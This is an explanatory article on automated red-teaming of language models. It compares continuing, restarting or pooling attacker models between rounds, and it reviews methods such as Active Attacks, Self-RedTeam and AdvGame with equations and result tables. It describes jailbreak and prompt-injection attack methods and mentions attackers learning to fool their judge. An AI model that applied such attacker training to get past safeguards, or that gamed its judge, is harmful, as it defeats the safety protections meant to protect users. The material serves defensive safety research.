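# Continuing or restarting the attacker model between red-team rounds

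## How a red-team round works and what the attacker carries into the next one

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it to help its developers find prompts that draw harmful or forbidden output from it. Human testers can write these prompts by hand, but the work is slow and expensive. Automated red-teaming trains a second language model, the attacker, to write prompts that work on the model under attack, the defender (also called the victim or the target). The developers then retrain the defender on the prompts that worked and run the attacker against it again. A round consists of attacker training followed by defender retraining.

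By the end of a round, the attacker has learned to beat a version of the defender that has since changed. For the next round, developers can keep training the same attacker, restart from the original model, or add saved copies (checkpoints) of earlier attackers and defenders to the training. How much these choices differ depends on the details of the training loop.

### One round, step by step

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) describes a red-team loop between two open-weight models, with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the attacker and Phi-4-mini-instruct as the defender. In each round, the attacker first reads 96 short descriptions of harmful behaviours from AdvBench, a public benchmark, and writes 16 attacks for each, or 1,536 in total. It is told that this is an authorised safety evaluation but is given no strategy, so it has to come up with its own. The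 defender answers every attack, and a third model, the judge, marks each attack as a success or a failure. The share of successes is the attack success rate. The attacker learns from the marks, writes a second batch of 1,536 attacks against the same defender, and learns from the marks on those too.

Each round ends with an update to the defender. Tava takes up to 64 successful attacks, pairs the harmful answer that each one drew with a short refusal, and trains the defender to prefer the refusal. The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. A defender trained only on these refusals could learn to refuse everyone, so Tava adds up to 32 harmless requests to the same batch, with the helpful answer as the preferred one. Tava ran the experiment three times, for twelve rounds each, so every attacker went through 24 updates and every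 defender through 12.

An attacker model can learn from a round's scores through supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model an input with a desired output and raises the probability of that output. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an output without being shown a desired one, the output is scored, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) built an early multi-round loop on supervised fine-tuning. Their attacker took a prompt that had worked in the previous round and wrote a similar one. If the new prompt also worked, the old prompt became a training input and the new one its desired output. Each round's attacker started from the previous round's final weights. Newer loops mostly use reinforcement learning.

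Tava's variant of it is GRPO (group-relative policy optimisation), which compares each attack with the other attacks on the same behaviour. The attack's "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \eta}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation over the sixteen attacks, and $\eta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If four of the sixteen succeed, each success gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and the update shifts probability from the failures to the successes. If all sixteen fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing about that behaviour. The same thing happens if all sixteen succeed.

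This matters most early in training. In the first three updates of Tava's runs, a median of about 4% of attacks succeeded, and only 39% of the groups gave the attacker anything to learn from. In the last three updates, those figures were 40% and 89%. An attacker that restarts from its original weights presumably returns to roughly the early rates, and it faces a harder defender than the original attacker did.

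Neither model's original weights change in this loop. Training adjusts only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model, and removing the adapter restores the original exactly. Restarting therefore only requires deleting the adapter, and nearly all the work is in the retraining that follows.

### The attacker's objective

An attacker with no reward except success could drift into unnatural strings that happen to work. The usual remedy is a penalty for straying from a fixed model. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, write the attacker's goal as the judge's expected score minus that penalty. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker maximises

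$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta,\; y \sim p_\phi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,s(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the attacker, $x$ a prompt that it writes, $p_\phi$ the defender, $y$ the defender's answer, and $s(x,y)$ the judge's score, for instance the probability that the answer is harmful. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

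$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\big[\log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big]$$

This term measures how much more likely the attacker's current prompts are under the attacker than under the reference. It is zero if the two models are the same and grows as the attacker specialises. The constant $\beta$ sets how much the judge score must rise to offset a given amount of drift.

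*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) defines the reference model as a frozen snapshot, typically taken after supervised fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning. If the attacker is trained with LoRA, the reference model needs no extra memory, because switching off the adapter recovers it. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) implement the penalty this way in *Learning to Attack and Defend*.

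GRPO also limits the attacker's movement in another way. Once an update has raised the probability of a token in a successful attack by more than a set fraction (20% in Tava's runs), the reward term no longer pushes it higher. This limit is relative to the attacker at the start of the current update. The KL penalty is relative to the base model, as Tava explains in a follow-up paper, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026). These two reference points may be close together over one update, but they can be far apart by round twelve.

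When the developers retrain the defender, $p_\phi$ changes and the rest of the formula can stay the same. The attacker's starting weights don't appear in the formula, and the best attacker under this objective doesn't depend on them. Any argument for continuing or restarting therefore has to be about which attacker training produces in a limited number of steps.

### What can be kept or reset

"Continue or restart" sounds like one switch. It's closer to six, and developers can set each of them separately.

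| Component | What keeping it preserves | What resetting it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker weights or adapter | Skill at attacking, along with the habits that came with it | Brings back the original model's spread of prompts and its low success rate |
| Optimiser state | Running averages of past gradients, which set the size and direction of the next steps | Removes momentum that built up against the old defender; the first steps are noisier |
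| Reference model | A fixed anchor, so that the penalty counts all drift since round one | Moving it to the latest attacker grants a new allowance of drift |
| Replay buffer | Earlier attacks and the rewards they earned | Discards rewards that no longer hold, and the head start with them |
| List of attack goals | Comparable rounds, and repeated attempts at the same behaviours | Sends the attacker to behaviours it hasn't practised on |
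| Set of defenders attacked | Practice against the weaknesses of older defenders | Spends all the practice on the newest one |

Tava's attacker only partly continues from its earlier training. The adapter carries over from update to update, the reference stays at the base model, and the same 96 behaviours are used every time. But every batch of training starts with a new optimiser state, there is no replay buffer, and the attacker trains against only the current defender. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a different mixture, outside red-teaming. When a long reinforcement-learning run became unstable and its scores on competitive programming problems suddenly fell, the developers reset the reference model and the optimiser state and continued training.

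The reference model is the component most likely to move without anyone having decided that it should. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, train an attacker against the safety filters of a financial-services system. After each round they merge the LoRA adapter into the attacker's weights, and they measure the KL penalty from the model with its adapter switched off. They don't discuss what follows, but if every round puts a new adapter on the merged weights, then switching it off gives last round's attacker and not the original. The penalty would then restrain the drift within a round and put no limit on the total over their 50 rounds. Tava's penalty, by contrast, pulls towards the same base model from the first update to the last. Two attackers can both "continue" and be under quite different constraints.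 (The loop that Liu and colleagues describe has no step that retrains the target, so it covers only the attacker's half of a round. It also draws four new goals each round, where Tava keeps one list.)

The replay buffer stores attacks with the rewards they earned against a particular defender. Once the developers have retrained that defender, an attack that used to succeed may well fail, so keeping the buffer without rescoring its contents means training the attacker on outdated rewards. Yun and colleagues empty the buffer when they restart their attacker. This is sensible, but it means a gain from the combined reset could come from either the restart or the emptied buffer.

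Developers can also restart the attacker from a different model. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads while it works. OpenAI had already trained several weaker red-teaming models over the previous six months. It initialised GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best general model at the time, rather than from one of those models, and then trained it against a set of past defenders.

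### Two things called replay

Researchers use "replay" to mean both showing a model old attacks during training and running the current attacker against old defenders. These methods need different materials and address different failures.

Old attacks are text. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, keep a pool of attacks that have succeeded and mix some of them into every batch on which the defender trains. For each attack the pool holds a count of how often it has worked and how often it has failed. Both counts shrink every round, so that evidence about an earlier defender fades. The purpose is to stop the defender from forgetting, which Yu and colleagues define through the attacks that worked at some earlier time $t_0$:

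$$F(t_0, t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ASR}_t(x) - \mathrm{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big]$$

$\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)$ is the probability that attack $x$ works on the defender at time $t$, and the defender counts as forgetful if the average rise in this probability exceeds some tolerance. This definition is lenient because a defender that learns to refuse an attack and later becomes as vulnerable to it as it was at the start scores zero. Detecting that loss would require measuring the rise from the time when the defender best resisted the attack.

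Because a saved defender is a model, it can respond to attacks written after it was saved. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which also deals with prompt injection, keeps frozen checkpoints of both the attacker and the defender. In some matches the current attacker and defender play each other and both learn, while in others a current model plays a frozen opponent and only the current model learns. The old attackers are meant to keep the defender practising against earlier attacks, and the old defenders give the attacker a wider range of behaviour to work against. Developers can also use old defenders only for testing. Wallace and colleagues ran successive attacker checkpoints against both earlier and later defender checkpoints to see whether the attacker had lost any abilities.

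A loop like that of Yu and colleagues can therefore do much to keep the defender from forgetting old attacks, but it doesn't directly keep the attacker from forgetting how to exploit older defenders. An attacker that faces only the newest defender can lose that ability, however many old attacks the defender has seen.

### Three positions and where they part

The argument for continuing from the last round's weights is that much of what an attacker learns is general skill, which still applies after the defender changes. Those who favour restarting argue that a trained attacker has settled into a few kinds of attack, so the original model has a better chance of finding the remaining weaknesses. Others favour training with a pool of saved attackers and defenders, because any single one gives only a partial view of its opponent.

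They disagree first about exploration. Training tends to narrow an attacker's output. Yu and colleagues measure this by sorting the attacks into 120 cells (12 categories of risk by 10 styles of attack) and dividing the entropy of the cells' shares $p$ by its maximum, which gives $H(p)/\log 120$. The value is 1 for an even spread and 0 if every attack falls in one cell. It does not predict whether a defender already retrained against the attacks found so far will push a narrowed attacker into new cells or leave it stuck.

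Another point of dispute is how much the attacker and the defender forget. If an attacker keeps its old skills while learning new ones, a pool adds little. If it loses them, continuing preserves less than it appears to, and a later defender could become vulnerable again to a family of attacks that no attacker still tries.

Another possible problem with continuing is loss of plasticity, the decline in a network's ability to learn new things after long training. It would count against continuing even if the attacker had neither narrowed nor forgotten anything, because the weights would be harder to train in the next round. Whether a LoRA adapter loses plasticity over a few dozen updates is an empirical question.

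The options also differ in how much compute they use. In every round, a restarted attacker repeats the early training in which most of its attempts fail and many groups carry no signal. A pool needs storage, though not much when the checkpoints are adapters, and time to run old defenders against new attacks. Continuing avoids both the repeated training and the pool's overhead, but the savings are real only if the continued attacker can still find what a restarted one would have found.

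## The case for continuing the same attacker

Most language models have little skill at writing attacks that work. Bullwinkel and colleagues used an uncensored Qwen2.5-14B, a version altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, to attack GPT-4.1. With a single prompt per behaviour, it succeeded on 22.5% of the test behaviours. The ordinary version of the same model, given the same instructions, succeeded on about 23%, so removing the refusals did not help. After attacker training, the model succeeded on 79.1%.

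The skill also works on defenders the attacker has never trained against. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained another attacker against GPT-4.1, in conversations of up to five turns, and ran it against Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The attacker succeeded on 82% to 93% of behaviours, depending on the model and the benchmark.

The main argument for continuing is that if an attacker's skill survives a move from one company's model to another's, it should also survive a round of patching to the same model, so restarting would discard most of what the attacker learned. But transfer between unrelated models may overstate how much carries over from round to round. Phi, Llama and Gemma had never been trained on this attacker's prompts, whereas a retrained defender has just been trained to refuse the attacks its attacker uses most.

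### Carrying the weights from one round to the next

Ge and colleagues argued in 2023 that a defender's weaknesses may change each time its developers retrain it, so the attacker has to keep adapting. Two of the attacks they compared didn't adapt. The first added strings of characters to the end of harmful requests to make the model comply, using strings that a search method called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) had found in advance. These strings drew the most harmful answers in the first round, then lost much of their effect after the defender's first retraining. The second, an attacker that only imitated examples in its prompt and whose weights never changed, did worst. Both results support training the attacker in every round, but they don't show that continuing the same attacker is better than restarting it, because a restarted attacker also trains in every round.

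Ge and colleagues' own loop, MART, continues its attacker, which learns only by imitating its own successes. The share of the attacker's new prompts that drew an unsafe answer went from 30% to 32%, then to 20% and 10%. At around 10%, after four rounds, they found it hard to collect enough successes for another round, and they suggested bringing in other attack methods or human testers. At that point, human annotators still flagged 8% of the defender's answers to a fixed set of attack prompts as unsafe, so a continued attacker can stall before the defender is safe.

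Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, applied the same approach to conversations of up to five turns. They first fine-tuned Zephyr-7B-beta on example attacks with written-out reasoning. Then they ran three rounds, drawing 600 attack goals for each, and every round started from the attacker weights that ended the last one. The attacker learns from pairs of possible next messages, one of which led to a better outcome for it than the other. Its loss is

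$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(q_w \mid s)}{\pi_t(q_w \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(q_l \mid s)}{\pi_t(q_l \mid s)}\right)$$

where $\pi_t$ is last round's attacker, $\pi_{t+1}$ is the one in training, $s$ is the conversation so far, $q_w$ and $q_l$ are the better and worse messages, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the new attacker shifts probability towards the better message, measured from where last round's attacker stood. Last round's attacker is therefore both the starting point and the reference model. At the start of every round the two attackers are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the drift from earlier rounds no longer counts. MTSA continues more completely than Tava's loop, where the penalty always refers to the base model.

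MTSA also offers the most direct evidence that skill accumulates. Guo and colleagues tested the attacker from each round on the same six models, and its average success rate rose from 58.1% to 61.1% to 63.9%. Success against Vicuna-7B rose from 51% to 64%, but against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 it rose by only 1.5 points over the two later rounds, which is three more successes on a test set of 200. None of the six models was a hardened defender. The later attackers also had more training than the first, and the experiment has no restarted attacker with the same total training, so it doesn't show whether continuing was more efficient than restarting.

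The financial-services loop of Liu and colleagues also continues its attacker, but its rounds are much smaller, with 48 attacks and one update to the attacker in each. The loop is designed for an attacker whose skill builds up. The attack goals start with detailed scaffolding, and as the attacker's wins accumulate, the loop introduces vaguer goals that leave more for the attacker to work out. An attacker restarted halfway through would face goals intended for an experienced one, unless the developers also reset the schedule of goals.

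The same paper points to a drawback of long memory. Liu and colleagues picked out 274 attacks that their judge model had scored as successes but whose written rationales looked doubtful. One of them reviewed all 274 by hand and found that none had achieved its goal. Because these cases were hand-picked, they don't give an error rate, and a wrong score doesn't prove that the attacker had learned to exploit the judge. But if an attacker picks up a habit that only fools the judge, continuing with the same attacker preserves that habit along with its real skill.

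### Keeping pace with the defender

In a loop with separate rounds, the defender stays fixed while the attacker trains, and the attacker is out of date by the time the defender has learned from its attacks. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, argue that this lag leads attackers to overfit to obsolete weaknesses and keeps defenders permanently behind. Their system, Self-RedTeam, removes the lag by having a single model play both roles. The model rewrites a plain request as an attack and then answers it, and a separate judge model scores the result. Half of the requests are harmless, so the defender can't win by refusing everything. Both roles learn from the same batch, and the next batch starts from the updated weights.

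One argument for the design comes from game theory. Suppose the judge gives safe and helpful answers a positive score, refusals zero and harmful answers a negative score. The attacker tries to lower the expected score and the defender tries to raise it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. If the defender's expected score on some prompt were negative, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender below zero. But the defender could then do better by refusing everything and scoring zero, so this wouldn't be an equilibrium. So at equilibrium the defender's expected score is at least zero on every possible prompt.

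Liu, Jiang and colleagues take this as a reason to train both roles together, because a fixed opponent stops the game from reaching equilibrium. They also accept that real training is unlikely to reach it exactly. The theorem supports adaptation on both sides, but it does not depend on where the attacker's weights come from. A restarted attacker would serve the argument just as well if it trained long enough to find the best reply to the current defender.

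One set of experiments compared self-play, in which the attacker and defender train together, with training only the attacker against a frozen defender. The attacker trained alone used a single tactic, out of a list of 35, in 86.3% of its attacks. Under self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%, and the effective number of tactics was 4.6 instead of 1.9. The attacker trained alone also preserved the intent of the original request only about 60% of the time. Neither attacker was restarted during training, so the difference comes from training the defender as well.

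The alternative for the defender was to train on a fixed set of attacks. The table below shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The middle four columns give attack success rates in percent on adversarial prompts from four benchmarks, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following, in which a judge preferred the model to GPT-4o.

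| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 74.2 | 21.7 | 13.1 | 36.9 |
| Defender only | 9.4 | 51.4 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 5.4 | 27.2 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 21.0 |
| Defender only, plus general fine-tuning | 12.2 | 50.5 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, plus general fine-tuning | 8.0 | 37.2 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 38.1 |

Self-play produces the safer defender in almost every comparison. The exception is DAN, a set of jailbreak prompts that circulated online, on which the two methods produce equally safe defenders once general fine-tuning is added. That fine-tuning is meant to restore the conversational ability that self-play alone had damaged, but it makes the defender somewhat less safe.

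In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) also object to separate rounds as inefficient and potentially unstable. Their system, AdvGame, updates both an attacker and a defender at every step. The attacker writes two versions of a request, the defender answers each version twice, and a judge picks the better of each pair. Both models learn from these choices. AdvGame rewards the attacker for getting real help with harmful requests and for getting harmless requests refused. The game isn't zero-sum, because an attacker that won whenever the defender lost could win by making the defender produce gibberish.

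To test whether the attacker needs to learn at all, Paulus and colleagues ran a version in which it learned only the correct output format. Attack success against the resulting defender was 16.6% on WildJailbreak, compared with 8.5% for the full system, and 15.0% on DAN, compared with 10.3%. On HarmBench the rates were nearly the same (5.1% and 4.7%).

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from a similar test. It also uses separate attacker and defender models, but trains them in alternating blocks, with one frozen while the other learns. The attacker warms up once on example attacks, then continues through every block without a reset. When Wen and colleagues froze the attacker after its warm-up, the defender was harder to attack on WildJailbreak (12.7% success, compared with 19.8% for the full system) but less useful, complying with 91.6% of harmless requests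 that resembled attacks instead of 96.8%. An attacker that keeps learning seems to help the defender tell attacks from innocent requests, which can matter more than minimizing the attack success rate.

A shorter delay may not always be better. Bullwinkel and colleagues switched between attacker and defender every ten steps in their main experiment and every step in a variant. The faster variant's defender was slightly less safe on three of four benchmarks and equally safe on the fourth, but the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. AdvGame generates its training text from a running average of each model's recent weights instead of the latest ones. When Paulus and colleagues removed the averaging, attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 49.5%. They suggest that a model that learns only from its latest version may overfit to recent changes. In these systems, the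 benefit seems to come from both sides adapting at all, and a small lag between them may help.

Wen and colleagues also tested attackers and defenders from different stages of MAGIC against each other, using 320 HarmBench prompts. The attacker improved early on, the defender caught up, and then the attacker had increasing difficulty making progress. The researchers describe this as the game settling into an equilibrium. The pattern could mean that the defender has no weaknesses left, or equally that the attacker can no longer find them. Training a fresh attacker against the final defender would help distinguish the two explanations.

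### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam can't restart its attacker without also erasing its defender, because the two are the same weights. This makes it the purest case of continuing the same attacker. One objection is that a model playing against itself will settle into attacking only weakly.

Paulus and colleagues argue that when the attacker and defender share weights, training for one role can affect the other, and the attacker may end up refusing to write harmful prompts. The defender would then see only mild prompts and look safe without having learned much. They add that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted in the right way is therefore unsafe to use as a defender. Wen and colleagues similarly argue that the two roles have opposite goals, so their training updates pull the shared weights in opposite directions.

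Self-RedTeam has some protection against this. A separate model judges who won, and the attacker loses reward if a rewritten prompt no longer has the intent of the original. The system also normalises rewards separately for each role, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues found critical for learning both roles in one model. Better evidence comes from attackers that weren't used in training. PAIR, in which another language model keeps revising a prompt until it works, succeeded 21.8% of the time against the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 10.8% of the time after self-play. The success rate of X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several turns, fell only from 76% to 66%. If the model's attacker and defender roles had only learned to cooperate, the model shouldn't have become harder for other attackers to break, so the collapse doesn't seem to have happened here, although the defender was still far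 from secure.

Separate models may still be the better design. For Qwen2.5-7B, Paulus and colleagues report attack success rates of 16.8% for Self-RedTeam and 4.7% for AdvGame on HarmBench, and 41.1% and 8.5% on WildJailbreak. But AdvGame also changes the judge, the reward and the training method. They also tested a version of AdvGame that is closer to Self-RedTeam. It used GRPO and numerical scores but kept the models separate and the game non-zero-sum. Its attack success rate was 14.9% on HarmBench and 22.3% on WildJailbreak. Separate weights and the non-zero-sum game together therefore account for at most about 2 points of the 12-point drop on HarmBench and 19 of the 33 on WildJailbreak.

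### What a head start is worth

None of these comparisons changes only the attacker's starting weights, but Bullwinkel and colleagues ran one that does. Their system, AdvGRPO, first trains the attacker alone to write single-prompt attacks, then trains both models together, starting from that attacker. In an ablation (an experiment that removes one component at a time), they started the attacker from the base model instead. They also tested the single-step switching described above, and summing the judge's scores before normalising them instead of normalising each score separately. Every version ran for 300 steps with three random seeds and a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct defender. The table gives the means and standard deviations, in percent.

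| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 1.9 ± 0.6 | 95.6 ± 1.8 | 73.3 ± 0.2 |
| Attacker starts from base model | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 | 3.1 ± 2.2 | 96.9 ± 1.0 | 73.3 ± 0.1 |
| Switching every step | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 1.9 ± 0.5 | 96.3 ± 1.0 | 73.5 ± 0.1 |
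| Scores combined before normalising | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 | 2.1 ± 1.4 | 96.8 ± 2.1 | 73.3 ± 0.1 |

Starting the attacker from the base model raised average attack success against the defender on all four safety benchmarks and left the defender's helpfulness and general knowledge about the same. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the higher attack success to the fact that deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. When both models start untrained, the defender soon blocks nearly every attack, and neither model has much to learn from. A strong starting attacker prevents the defender from dominating early in training.

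The evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages. The largest gap is ten points, on WildJailbreak, but the version without the head start has a standard deviation of 17 points across three seeds, so at least one of its runs must have gone much better or worse than the others. The training budget also favours the head start, because that attacker gets its single-prompt training in addition to the 300 steps, while the base-model attacker gets only the 300 steps. In the co-training run whose curves Bullwinkel and colleagues describe in detail, the rewards converged only after around 500 steps. A longer run, or one with equal total training, might have narrowed the gap.

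More importantly, the ablation tests the start of co-training, not a reset between rounds. Both attackers face the same untrained defender at the first step. An attacker that restarts between rounds faces a hardened defender, which should make its early training more difficult. In AdvGRPO, a weak attacker gets only ten steps before the defender trains again, but in a loop with separate rounds, developers can leave the defender frozen until the new attacker has caught up. They can also restart from the single-prompt checkpoint instead of the base model, which would keep the head start and discard only the habits that the attacker acquired against later defenders. The ablation therefore supports giving every attacker some preparation, but it doesn't show that the preparation has to include all the earlier rounds.

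MAGIC reports a similar ablation with a more mixed result. Wen and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often refused to rewrite harmful requests, which is why they warm up their attacker. But when they trained a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct defender with the base model as its attacker, attack success on WildJailbreak was 8.0%, lower than the full system's 19.8%. That defender was less helpful, though. It complied with 87.6% of harmless requests that looked like attacks, instead of 96.8%, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 28.2% instead of 33.2%. (The paper doesn't make clear whether the base-model attacker kept learning during the game.) In AdvGRPO, by contrast, the weaker start left the defender easier to attack and equally helpful. A poorly prepared attacker seems to damage the defender's training in both cases, but the damage can be to either safety or helpfulness.

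### The attacker as a product

The last argument for continuing is that the attacker is itself useful. Paulus and colleagues present theirs as a general red-teaming tool that developers can point at any model. They tested it on HarmBench, where it wrote ten prompts per behaviour and succeeded if any of them worked. Against the original Qwen2.5-7B it succeeded on 55.6% of behaviours, more than PAIR (45.0%) and a tree-search method called TAP (48.8%) but less than GCG (61.6%). Against the original Llama-3.1-8B it succeeded on 34.4%, the lowest of the four methods. Its practical advantage is that it writes prompts without search or feedback from the model under attack. However, these tests don't show how well it does on unfamiliar models, because the AdvGame defenders started from these same two models.

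An attacker can also be useful without training over many rounds. The AdvGRPO attacker that transferred well to Phi, Llama and Gemma had trained only against GPT-4.1, which stayed fixed throughout. Developers can save a finished attacker and keep using it to test new models, even if they restart the attacker they train for the next round.

OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 rather than from one of its earlier red-teaming models. The newer, stronger general model may have offered more than the old attackers' experience. Experiments with a single base model can't reveal this limit on the case for continuing. An attacker's accumulated skill is tied to its weights, so a company that releases a better model every few months has a reason to start again from the new one, even if the old attacker is still improving.

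## The case for restarting the attacker from its base model

Training an attacker for many rounds tends to make it repetitive. In Tava's three runs, attacks on the same behaviour became more alike over twelve rounds, as the average distance between their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) fell to 61–63% of its starting value.

An attacker that relies on one kind of attack can get stuck when the defender changes. Suppose 99% of its prompts belong to one attack family, and the defender's next retraining blocks that family completely. In a batch of 128 prompts, only one or two will come from other families, and those may fail too, so the attacker gets almost no signal about what to try next. The base model succeeds less often overall, but more of its prompts would fall outside the blocked family.

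The clearest published case for restarting is Yun and colleagues' method, Active Attacks. It combines the restart with several other changes, so isolating the restart's contribution takes some work.

### How Active Attacks works

Most reinforcement learning trains an attacker to maximise its expected score, which it can do by repeating its single best prompt. Active Attacks builds on a different method, the generative flow network or GFlowNet, which trains the attacker to write each prompt $x$ with a probability proportional to its reward $R(x)$:

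$$p_\theta(x) = \frac{R(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} R(x')$$

An ideal GFlowNet attacker samples prompts in proportion to their reward, so if one attack family accounts for 90% of the total reward and another for 10%, it writes a tenth of its prompts in the second family. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (2024) applied GFlowNets to red-teaming because existing attackers either collapsed onto a few attacks or failed to find effective ones, even with an explicit bonus for novelty.

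Yun and colleagues found that GFlowNet attackers collapse too. The six prompts they show from one such attacker are all attempts to locate people's private information. Their explanation is that an attacker that has found high-reward prompts has little reason to explore further. Active Attacks therefore takes the reward away from those prompts by retraining the defender. The procedure is as follows:

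1. Fine-tune the attacker, Qwen2.5-1.5B, for 200 steps on example prompts. This warm-up model is both the starting point and the reference model.
2. Train the attacker as a GFlowNet for 1,000 steps against the current defender, and add every successful prompt to a permanent dataset.
3. Retrain the defender to refuse the prompts collected so far.
4. Reset the attacker to the warm-up model, empty its replay buffer, and return to step 2.
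5. After 5,000 attacker steps in total, train a final attacker to imitate the prompts in the dataset.

By default, this produces five short-lived attackers and four retrainings of the defender. The retrainings add less than 6% to the training time.

Active Attacks resets the attacker to a warm-up model rather than the raw model, but the warm-up model is probably still a very weak attacker. For comparison, Yun and colleagues tested an attacker trained only to imitate harmful prompts from two public datasets, and it succeeded about 1.6% of the time against defenders with no extra safety training. Each reset therefore probably erases almost all of the attacker's success rate.

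But the attacker has time to recover, because the defender stays fixed for 1,000 attacker steps, compared with ten in the ablation by Bullwinkel and colleagues.

### Keeping the memory in data

Each reset erases what the attacker learned, but the dataset keeps every successful prompt. The defender is retrained on all of them each time, which should stop it from forgetting what it learned earlier. At the end, the final attacker also gets the five attackers' successful prompts from the dataset.

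Storing the memory as text has some advantages over storing it in weights. Developers can read the prompts, remove duplicates and test old attacks on a new defender. They can also delete attacks that the judge wrongly scored as successes, like the 274 that Liu and colleagues found, whereas a continued attacker that has learned from such mistakes has to unlearn the habit. (If nobody checks the dataset, the final attacker will imitate the mistakes along with everything else.)

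A list of successful prompts records only part of what an attacker has learned. It leaves out the failed attempts, which might show how to adapt when a defender refuses. Many of the prompts also worked only on an earlier defender. Training the final attacker to imitate these prompts gives it a wide repertoire but doesn't necessarily make it good at finding new attacks.

A middle course between continuing and restarting is to start each round from a model trained to imitate the dataset collected so far. It would begin with more skill than the warm-up model and probably more variety than the last attacker. Active Attacks trains such a model only at the end, so the experiments don't show how well it would work as a starting point.

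### What the experiments found

Yun and colleagues compared six ways of producing attacks on four defenders with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each method, they collected 1,024 prompts, fine-tuned a copy of the defender to refuse them, and then attacked that copy with prompts from all six methods. They repeated everything with three random seeds and gave all the reinforcement-learning methods the same number of training steps. Like Active Attacks, the plain GFlowNet method ended by training a final attacker to imitate the collected prompts, so that stage can't explain the difference between their results.

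The table gives the defence rate, which is the percentage of attacks that a defender withstood, averaged over the four defenders. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement-learning method, and PPO is a more elaborate one, used here with a bonus for novel prompts.

| Defender trained on prompts from | REINFORCE attacks | PPO attacks | GFlowNet attacks | Active Attacks | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
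| No attacker | 7.85 | 18.48 | 3.45 | 11.25 | 39.59 |
| REINFORCE | 99.98 | 82.96 | 62.85 | 45.04 | 81.48 |
| PPO | 86.56 | 100.00 | 60.83 | 51.47 | 82.86 |
| GFlowNet | 93.39 | 83.56 | 97.89 | 71.86 | 91.00 |
| Active Attacks | 100.00 | 99.28 | 99.76 | 99.56 | 99.71 |

In the main comparison, the defender trained with Active Attacks averages 99.71%, against 91.00% for the one trained with the same GFlowNet method without the scheme. Both averages include two sets of attacks that rarely work even on an untrained defender, which makes every defender look safer than it is. They also include Active Attacks' own prompts, which favours the defender trained on prompts from that source. Without those prompts, the averages are 99.7% and 94.8%, so a little over half of the gap remains. The defender trained with Active Attacks also does better against REINFORCE and PPO, neither of which supplied training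 prompts to either defender.

Active Attacks produces prompts that cover a wider range of attacks. A defender trained on them can resist nearly everything the other methods produce, while a defender trained on GFlowNet prompts is still vulnerable to some attacks. The prompts from Active Attacks are not individually stronger. The top row shows that they succeed against untrained defenders about 89% of the time, compared with about 97% for the plain GFlowNet.

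The paper's best-known figure is an improvement in "cross-attack success" from 0.07% to 31.28%, which Yun and colleagues describe as a relative gain of more than 400 times. It is easy to read this as one attacker's success rate before and after an improvement, but the two numbers come from attacks on different defenders:

- 31.28% is the share of Active Attacks' prompts that succeeded against a defender trained on GFlowNet prompts.
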